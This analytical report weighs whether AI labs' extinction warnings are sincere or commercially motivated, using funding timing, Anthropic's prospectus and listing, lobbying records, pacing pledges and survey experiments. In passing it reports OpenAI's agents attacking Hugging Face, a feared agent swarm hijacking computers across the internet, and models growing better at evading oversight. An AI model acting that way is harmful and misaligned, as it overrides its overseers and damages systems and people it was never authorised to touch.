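| 23 September 2024 | Altman publishes an essay that doesn't mention extinction | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation nine days later |
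| 8 May 2025 | Altman tells the Senate that requiring approval for powerful AI would be "disastrous" | OpenAI had announced $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation on 31 March |
| Late January 2026 | Amodei publishes a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos | By June, The State of AI refers to "near-trillion-dollar valuations" in the industry |
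| 12–13 September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower AI development | Anthropic is preparing to list its shares |

The January 2026 essay fits the accusation best, but newspapers had already reported a planned round at about $350 billion, so investors had probably agreed on most of the price without it. Altman's essay of September 2024 appeared even closer to a funding round, but it was cheerful, so its timing is not evidence that fear raises money.

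Chance alone would often place a warning shortly before a funding round. If a lab's leaders issue warnings at random, on average once every 14 days, we should expect 30/14, or about 2.1, in the 30 days before any round. The chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−30/14), or about 88 per cent. If a critic checks five rounds, the chance of finding a warning before every one is still more than half.

A stricter definition makes the test more useful. Suppose the critic counts only the chief executive's statements about extinction, and these come every 90 days on average. The chance of one in a given 30-day window then falls to 28 per cent, and the chance of finding one before each of five rounds by coincidence is about one in 550. But the critic has to choose the definition before checking the dates, because otherwise some interview or blog post will always qualify.

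The 88 per cent figure is also right only if warnings come independently, but in practice one resignation or incident sets off several. If warnings came in bursts of four, with a burst every 56 days on average, the overall rate would be the same but the chance of finding any in the 30 days would be about 41 per cent. A good investigator would account for the bursts by comparing the weeks before funding rounds with other weeks in the same lab's history.

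Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. That is about 3.4 times its valuation in February. But in the first half of the year it was earning revenue at seven times the pace of 2025. Warnings may have contributed something to the rise in valuation, but the growth in sales is enough to explain it.

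### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Its risk section runs to more than 90 pages and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models are getting better at evading oversight, and that their abilities may advance faster than the company's safety measures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says a catastrophic incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

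Listing extinction as a risk in a prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings. Investors in the United States can sue a company whose prospectus omits an important risk, but they are unlikely to win damages over a disclosed risk that never materialised. A cynical company that had talked about extinction for years would therefore list it too, because leaving it out would give its opponents an obvious argument. A list of risk factors is also not much of a sales pitch, since lawyers draft it to protect the company.

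A company has more freedom in how it describes its business and mission, so those passages are better evidence of which image it thinks will appeal to investors. Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears extinction himself, read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. He and Mills can both be right, because the same sentence may be extreme for a prospectus and mild for Anthropic. If Anthropic's executives and bankers had thought fear raised the share price, they would probably have emphasised the danger more. This is evidence against the hype theory, at least for investors in a large, established lab, though it rests partly on one reader's judgement of tone.

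In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. This is true, but a prospectus is meant to inform investors, so Chakravorti proposes a second document for the public.

Anthropic also tells investors that its reputation for caution can hurt its business. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. According to the prospectus, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

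### Talking before a listing

The rules on promotion make statements from this period harder to interpret. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer shares to the public before it files its prospectus, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats publicity that builds investors' interest as an offer. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". In 2004 Salesforce postponed its listing after The New York Times published a profile of its chief executive, and Google added a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus.

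Companies can still publish the factual information that they regularly give customers. Another exemption protects statements made more than 30 days before the filing, if they don't mention the share sale and the company takes reasonable steps to stop their further distribution during those 30 days.

Amodei's September essay appeared about six weeks before the prospectus. He could not have counted on that gap, though, because a week before the essay appeared, the prospectus was due in late September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026). If he wrote the essay to advertise the shares, he took a legal risk. But a call for regulation isn't obviously promotional, and someone who has written about AI's dangers for years can say he was carrying on as usual.

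The same rules give executives a reason to keep quiet. If a lab's leaders stop warning of danger in the months before a listing, they may be trying to calm investors or following their lawyers' advice.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic had already postponed its listing, but Reuters reported this on 5 September, three days before Coxon resigned, so the delay was not a response to his resignation. The company also had strong reasons to want the money. Mowshowitz estimates it had $131 billion in hand against about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A leader would list the company whether he believed his lab must stay at the frontier to make AI safe or simply wanted to be rich.

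### How to measure the effect on a share price

Economists use an *event study* to estimate how a piece of news affected a share. They first look at a period before the news, often 120 trading days or more, to find out how the share usually moves with the market. This gives them a prediction for the day of the news:

predicted return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *β* is how strongly the share responds to the market, and *α* is its average return when the market doesn't move. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the predicted one. If it is much larger than the share's usual unexplained movement, the news may have caused it.

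Subtracting the predicted return matters most when the whole market is moving. On 5 November 2026, the worst day of the AI sell-off and two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.36 per cent. Nvidia fell about 9 per cent and Alphabet, which builds frontier models through Google DeepMind, fell 2.2 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026). Let us assume that Nvidia has a *β* of 1.8, Alphabet has a *β* of 1, and *α* is close to zero for both. Nvidia's predicted return is −7.8 per cent and its abnormal return is −1.2 per cent, which would be unremarkable for such a volatile share. Alphabet's abnormal return is +2.2 per cent, meaning that its shares fell less than predicted.

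Companies that supply data centres lost the most. An index of chipmakers fell 12.3 per cent, the chipmaker AMD about 17 per cent, and Nebius, which rents out computing power, about 15 per cent. 字母榜 attributes much of the sell-off to fears that the newly elected politicians would restrict data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction bans might affect around 30 per cent of the new US capacity planned for 2028. Investors also doubted whether the huge spending on AI would ever produce matching profits. If they had feared a strict law on frontier models, or extinction, Alphabet's shares would probably have fallen further than they did.

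The September warnings had no such obvious effect on shares. Shares in Nebius and a similar company, CoreWeave, peaked on 6 October, four weeks after Coxon's thread, and had lost half their value by 5 November. The warnings may have helped to inflate AI shares, or investors may have ignored them, and two volatile shares are too little evidence to tell which.

The warnings may also have had an indirect effect by feeding the public hostility to AI that alarmed investors in November. If so, they eventually cost the industry a great deal. The headline of Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) describes that hostility as a possible threat to the listing. But many voters disliked data centres because of their electricity bills, and share prices don't show how much of the backlash came from talk of extinction.

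### Why the method fails for private labs

Anthropic had no daily share price during any of these events. Investors in a private company negotiate a price once every few months, often with special terms that make the new price hard to compare with the last one. Between two rounds a lab may issue a dozen warnings, release three models and double its revenue, and an event study can't show which of these raised the price.

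Substitutes for a share price are not much better. Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, cut the chance that Anthropic would list in 2026 from nearly 90 per cent before the election to below 60 per cent after it. That fall reflects the whole sell-off and can't be tied to any particular statement. Shares in a listed company that owns part of a lab may respond too little to be useful. If a company worth $2 trillion owns a tenth of a lab worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent jump in the lab's value should raise the owner's shares by only 0.25 per cent, too little to notice on an ordinary day.

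Anthropic listed on 19 November. Investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation and later of $1.5 trillion. After the sell-off, one large investor thought it should be closer to $1 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 凤凰网's *美股大跌冲击Anthropic上市计划* (2026). The company sold its shares at $83 and raised about $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. Stan reported that the price closed just above $97 on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

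News reports disagreed about what Anthropic was worth even after its shares had a public price. Bhuiyan's figure of $1.3 trillion uses the closing price of $97, while CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* gives more than $2 trillion at the day's high of $114.99. The high was only 19 per cent above the close, so the two figures must also use different numbers of shares, perhaps because one includes shares promised but not yet issued. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion using one share count and more than $1.4 trillion using the other. Comparing valuations before and after a warning therefore requires the same share count for both.

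An event study of Anthropic is now possible in principle. On 30 November the company said that it would delay training its next model, and its shares jumped, according to the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may value caution, but the jump is weak evidence of that. The shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few to estimate *β*, their sensitivity to the market. Investors were also reacting to several pieces of news at once, because Amodei's essay that day also called for new laws and an industry-wide slowdown, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

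A convincing study would need many warnings. If a typical warning moved Anthropic's shares by 1 per cent, and they moved by about 4 per cent on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, averaging over *n* warnings would reduce the noise to 4/√*n* per cent. It would take 64 warnings to reduce the noise to half the size of the effect, or about two and a half years of data at one warning every 14 days. Investors may also have stopped reacting to repeated warnings, which would shrink the effect, so the study would take even longer.

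The published claims about warnings and valuations have much less evidence behind them. Neither The State of AI nor Bareis measured the effect they describe, and Swoboda and colleagues found no good evidence of one. None of the three works isolates an effect of warnings on a lab's valuation, in either direction.

### Others who gain from fear or from calm

Lab employees have a financial interest in the share price. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Coxon could not, because he had forfeited his shares. But anyone who asks what a lab gains by warning of danger should also ask what outsiders gain by warning, and what others gain by saying there is nothing to fear.

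Safety charities raise money from donors who are afraid of AI. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than half a billion dollars on paper. The institute's staff own no shares in it, so such a gift doesn't enrich them the way a stock market listing enriches lab employees. It does pay salaries and buy influence, though, and a charity that announced that the danger had passed would struggle to raise next year's budget. But a charity with enough money for many years has less need to frighten new donors.

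Authors earn money from fear too, though usually much less. If a book about extinction sold 100,000 copies at $30 with a 15 per cent royalty, its authors would earn $450,000. An investor with $1 billion in AI companies would lose $100 million if a new law cut their value by a tenth. That gives the investor over 200 times as much at stake in keeping the public calm. The smaller stake doesn't make the author more honest, since people will shade the truth for a modest income and a lot of attention, and a billionaire may care more about being right than about another $100 million. But a critic who brings up Soares's royalties should also bring up Marc Andreessen's investments and Jensen Huang's chip sales.

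Outside evaluators may have a reason to go easy on the labs. Amodei wants independent testers to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Karpf argues that a tester who works in Anthropic's offices, with the same skills as the staff but a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to that between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud. Praise from such a tester would be weaker evidence than a finding that embarrasses the lab.

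## Conduct: costs accepted and laws lobbied for

We can't yet tell from share prices whether warnings are profitable, but lab leaders and their staff also make sacrifices. In theory, a sacrifice is good evidence of belief when someone pretending to believe would refuse to make it. Most real sacrifices are harder to interpret, because they earn goodwill or because the person making them can stop at any time.

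### One researcher's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and threatened to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million and that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

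Vox reported on the agreements that May. Within days, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned equity and released former staff from the promise, so Kokotajlo kept his equity. His refusal is still strong evidence because he expected to lose the equity when he refused, and no journalist had yet written about the agreements.

The refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI. Someone with a grudge might also give up money for that freedom, and so might someone who planned to make a living as a critic, as Kokotajlo now does as head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But very few people would risk most of their family's wealth on such a plan.

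In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former lab employees published a letter asking AI companies to stop using confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risk. The request suggests they thought other people were keeping quiet. According to the New York Post (2024), 11 of the 13 had worked or still worked at OpenAI. The Hill reported that six signed anonymously.

### A thousand signatures

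Two years later, speaking up had become much easier. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders among the signers. By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signers, and Fortune (2026) also names the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them.

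The letter's signers asked only that a slowdown be made possible and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some went further in their own statements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Signing the letter cost each employee very little money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer owns $2 million of shares and that a government slowdown would cut their value by a fifth. If the whole letter made a slowdown one percentage point more likely, it would cost her $4,000 on average. She is one of more than a thousand signers, so her signature accounts for about $4 of that. Someone who didn't care about the danger could easily afford to sign to please her colleagues.

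Signing could also have annoyed her employer, though probably not by much. Amodei had signed too, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Even so, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a programmer saved that day, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. About 24 per cent hid their names, compared with 46 per cent of the much smaller group in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 signers were attacking their employers' contracts.

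The anonymous signatures are better evidence of sincerity than they may seem, because the signers got no public credit, and someone signing to impress colleagues would want them to see the name. The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI is common inside the labs, but it is weak evidence of how much any one signer would give up.

### Anthropic slows its own schedule

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) went further than the letter Amodei had signed. It proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors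 did.

His two reasons were that AI was speeding up the building of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The warning is unusually specific, with a deadline of September 2027, and he will lose some credibility if nothing of the kind looks possible by then.

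In November he announced what Anthropic would do alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents these measures as first steps towards the law he wants Congress to pass. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the main ones:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
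- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.
- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior people who build its models.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. A commercially minded rival would not give up that much of its lead without getting something in return.

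Others doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its computing power to the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought a fake delay would be reckless because someone inside the company would expose it. Anthropic's internal schedule from before the decision would settle the matter. If it shows a pretraining run planned for November, the company gave something up. The embedded evaluators could check the schedule, and their confirmation would be much stronger evidence than another essay.

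The six-week delay may do little for safety even if it is real. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group wants a much longer pause and so has a reason to find six weeks inadequate, but it estimates a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

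A low estimate of the benefit doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, because people can make real sacrifices that achieve very little. But the estimate is low because so much of Anthropic's research carries on during the delay, which also means the company gives up less than it would in a six-week halt.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. At the $1.3 trillion valuation of its first day, that would be about $90 billion, far more than six weeks of lost sales. But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption circulated over the same weekend, another reason to doubt that the delay explains the rise. Amodei also couldn't have known how investors would react. However, he announced the delay 11 days after the listing, when the company already had its $81 billion.

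Anthropic's reputation for caution had suffered by then. Nolan reports that in the days around the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, with Coxon among the speakers. Because Anthropic markets itself as the responsible choice, it had a commercial reason to answer these critics.

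### Slowing down together

Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic imposed on itself. A critic may call this hypocrisy, but a sincere person may also act this way in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

Suppose two labs each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a lab that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each lab will race, and each will sincerely want a rule that stops them both. A cartel has the same structure. Two oil producers would each like to pump more while the other holds back, and both would welcome an enforceable agreement to keep output low. So a lab's support for everyone slowing down together doesn't show whether it fears catastrophe or competition.

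Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a candid account of why the proposal might work, but it also means the leading lab gives up little by supporting it. The restrictions he proposes are more informative than his support. He wants to limit the use of new models in research and to let evaluators in, whereas a cartel would want to limit sales or hold up prices and would keep outsiders away from its records.

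OpenAI's proposal raises the same difficulty, because OpenAI gives up nothing until competitors agree to the limits it proposed. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs prove their safeguards adequate before building more capable systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Altman and Brockman wanted labs to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this measure would be easy to game.

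OpenAI had already suffered a more tangible setback in the summer. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported. But a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has legal and practical reasons to stop, whether or not it worries about extinction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the labs needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

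### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most expensive public refusal was over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not extinction risk. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it allow every lawful use of its models. Amodei refused to give up the company's exceptions for those two uses, which led President Trump to ban federal use of the models. Hegseth also called the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

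A company that cared only about revenue would probably have looked for a quiet compromise. Hegseth had made his threats in advance, so Amodei knew roughly what might happen if he refused. Anthropic also benefited from refusing, since its chatbot, Claude, went to the top of Apple's download chart and the company avoided a revolt among employees who had joined because of its principles. But it could hardly have counted on those benefits to outweigh a ban by the federal government.

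The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept large losses for some of their stated principles. It is only indirect evidence that they believe AI could cause human extinction, because someone can object to mass surveillance while thinking that talk of superintelligence is nonsense.

### Promises the labs weakened

In the same month, Anthropic gave up a promise about catastrophe. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it not to train models beyond certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic stopping while its competitors rushed ahead would not help anyone.

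That is the familiar argument that someone worse would build the technology instead. It may be right, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023, when the promise was attracting staff and praise. The policy was an attempt at tying hands, and Anthropic removed the constraint as keeping the promise became more likely to require a sacrifice. The delay in November was a real step back towards caution, but the company can reverse it, whereas the old policy was supposed to leave it no choice.

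OpenAI's record is worse. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to that share. In April 2025 OpenAI said in a revised safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections.

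These retreats fit either a company that never meant its promises or one that meant them but gave way under pressure. Coxon said he feared the latter would happen at Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly judges Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, writing that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at a cost.

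### Two objections to the pacing plan

David Sacks, who still advises President Trump, thinks the plan is a bid for protection. In September he told the labs to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to their wanting the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process that would replace product liability. When Amodei set out his legislation in November, Sacks called it regulatory capture. The cartel line spread among conservatives, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses it as its subheading.

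Amodei's second essay contradicts half of the September charge. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm trying to capture its regulator would ordinarily ask for the opposite on both points, because one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules and a certificate of compliance is most useful as a defence in court.

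The antitrust objection is stronger. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and an exemption that let labs discuss their training schedules might also let them discuss prices. That would depend on the exemption's wording, which nobody has drafted yet.

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but doesn't think firms should set their own pace or design the rules that bind them. He argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making competitors adopt the testing it already does, and will revise his proposals when they get in Anthropic's way. Karpf points out that bank supervisors can work inside a bank because the government requires the bank to admit them, whereas evaluators who are present by invitation have much less power.

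The abandoned pause commitment supports Karpf's objection. The November essay partly answers it, because Amodei now wants government to be able to block both training runs and releases. But the objection would hold even if every lab leader had good intentions, so evidence of sincerity can't refute it.

The labs have also lost some political goodwill by speaking out. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. If the labs intended their warnings to win over policymakers, they were not succeeding by October.

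### What the labs asked legislators for

A speech about regulation commits a company to very little, so its record on bills is better evidence. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the most capable models should need a licence. But the following month Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the AI Act. OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, and so should not automatically fall under the strictest rules.

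These documents are close to the private evidence that the tobacco comparison calls for, but they don't show that OpenAI disbelieved in the danger. It could fear superintelligence and still think that GPT-3 was harmless. The documents do contradict the idea that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation to keep competitors out, because in private it was asking for less regulation.

The final Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that took the most computing power to train. Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, campaigned against such duties in late 2023 with help from their governments. They evidently feared that the duties would burden challengers, which gives the capture theory some support here. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

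California's SB 1047 is much harder for the theory to explain. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government, but in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.

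Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including one removing the state's power to penalise a lab before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. More than 100 current and former employees of leading labs signed a letter supporting the bill, several of them against their employer's position. Musk, who runs an AI company, also supported it.

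The bill covered only the largest models, which protected start-ups. Newsom gave this limit as his reason for the veto, saying it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

California's next attempt, SB 53, was much less demanding. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed the European code or a similar federal agreement. Encode's Nathan Calvin later said that, while the bill was being debated, OpenAI had subpoenaed his private communications about it. OpenAI said the subpoena concerned its legal fight with Musk.

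New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill that Alex Bores wrote, followed a similar course. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that its fines could hurt smaller companies, and Bores replied that the bill didn't apply to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic then praised it. The industry's super PAC network had already made Bores its first target.

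| Rule | Who is exempt | Who bears the burden | Who opposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Models below a computing-power threshold | The largest labs, and any challenger that reaches the threshold | OpenAI in private, on an early draft; Mistral and Aleph Alpha |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models that cost less than $100 million to train | The largest labs | OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors; Anthropic until amended |
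| SB 53 | Nearly all duties spare developers with revenue under $500 million | The largest labs | Meta and industry groups; OpenAI sought an easier route to compliance |
| RAISE Act, as signed | Developers with revenue under $500 million | The largest labs | Andreessen's firm and industry groups; Clark criticised an early version |
| Amodei's federal proposal | Undecided, but aimed at frontier models | Frontier labs, Anthropic included | Sacks |

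A threshold doesn't remove every advantage of size. Suppose compliance costs each covered company $5 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would be exempt, avoiding a cost equal to a quarter of its revenue. A company with revenue of $600 million would pay about 0.8 per cent of it, and one with $30 billion would pay less than 0.02 per cent. If these laws protect anyone, they protect the largest companies from medium-sized challengers, and there are few of those at the frontier. None of the laws in the table has the features Yandle looked for, such as lighter standards for existing firms.

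Large AI companies and investors led the opposition to the American bills, so their lobbying doesn't fit well with the claim that labs use fear to win burdensome laws. OpenAI's conduct looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying for lighter rules, though the company spoke warmly of regulation in general. This is evidence that OpenAI's public position was strategic, but it is weak evidence about whether Altman fears extinction. Anthropic has supported stricter rules than its competitors have, but until November it usually did so once the rules required little that it wasn't already doing.

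Policies that both address the labs' fears and help their profits are better candidates for regulatory capture. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. He also wants strict controls on chip exports to China. These measures might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they would certainly hurt the Chinese labs that undercut Anthropic's prices. Willison notes that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from a letter supporting models that anyone can download, though Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them.

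### Which acts separate believers from pretenders

The last column of the table gives the most that each act can show about the actor's sincerity.

| Act | Cost to the actor | Can the actor reverse it? | Commercial benefit | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's agreement | Most of his family's wealth, as he expected at the time | No | None he could count on | Separates: a pretender would almost certainly have signed |
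| Employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | A few dollars and perhaps some friction at work | The signature is public, but commits them to nothing | Little | Fits both; anonymous signers are slightly better evidence |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A large contract and much government business | Only with embarrassment | Downloads and staff loyalty | Separates on surveillance and weapons, and says little about extinction |
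| Anthropic delays pretraining | Up to half of a three-month lead, if the delay is real | It can resume at will but can't recover the weeks | Better security, and possibly a higher share price | Leans towards sincere; confirmation from evaluators would strengthen it |
| Anthropic moves over 100 staff to safety | Slower progress on new models | Yes | Safer products sell better | Leans slightly towards sincere |
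| Anthropic waits 14 days before research use | Two weeks' use of each new model in research | Yes, since it is an experiment | Little | Fits both until the wait becomes expensive |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Secrecy, and the risk of a damaging report | Yes, unless a law requires them | Trust from customers and regulators | Fits both until evaluators publish something harmful to it |
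| OpenAI proposes shared capability limits | None until competitors agree | Yes | Would restrain competitors too | Fits both |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | None; it gains freedom | Yes | Keeps it in the race | Fits both, but makes its other promises less credible |
| Anthropic endorses SB 53 | Mostly work it was already doing | Not once the bill is law | Competitors must do the same work | Fits both |
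| Amodei rejects a shield against lawsuits and state laws | Potentially very large | Yes, until Congress passes a bill | None | Leans towards sincere, if he holds to it when Congress drafts the text |
| OpenAI calls for regulation and opposes SB 1047 | None | Yes | Avoids audits and penalties | Leans towards strategic on regulation, not on whether it fears AI |

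## Experiments: what risk warnings and hidden sponsorship do to audiences

Lobbying records and forfeited shares are evidence about the people who issue the warnings, while experiments on audiences test whether the alleged strategy of promoting AI through warnings would work. The experiments can't reveal anyone's motive, because a sincere warning and a cynical one can use the same words and have the same effect. But if talk of extinction put customers off, using it to sell AI would be a mistake, and companies usually drop sales pitches that fail.

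### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Researchers have tested the distraction charge more directly than any other part of the accusation. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so the texts differed in topic but hardly in style.

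Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction theory is right, concern about present harms should have fallen at the same time.

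| Rating of present harms | Survey | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
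| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment for the number of tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent cut-off, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average.

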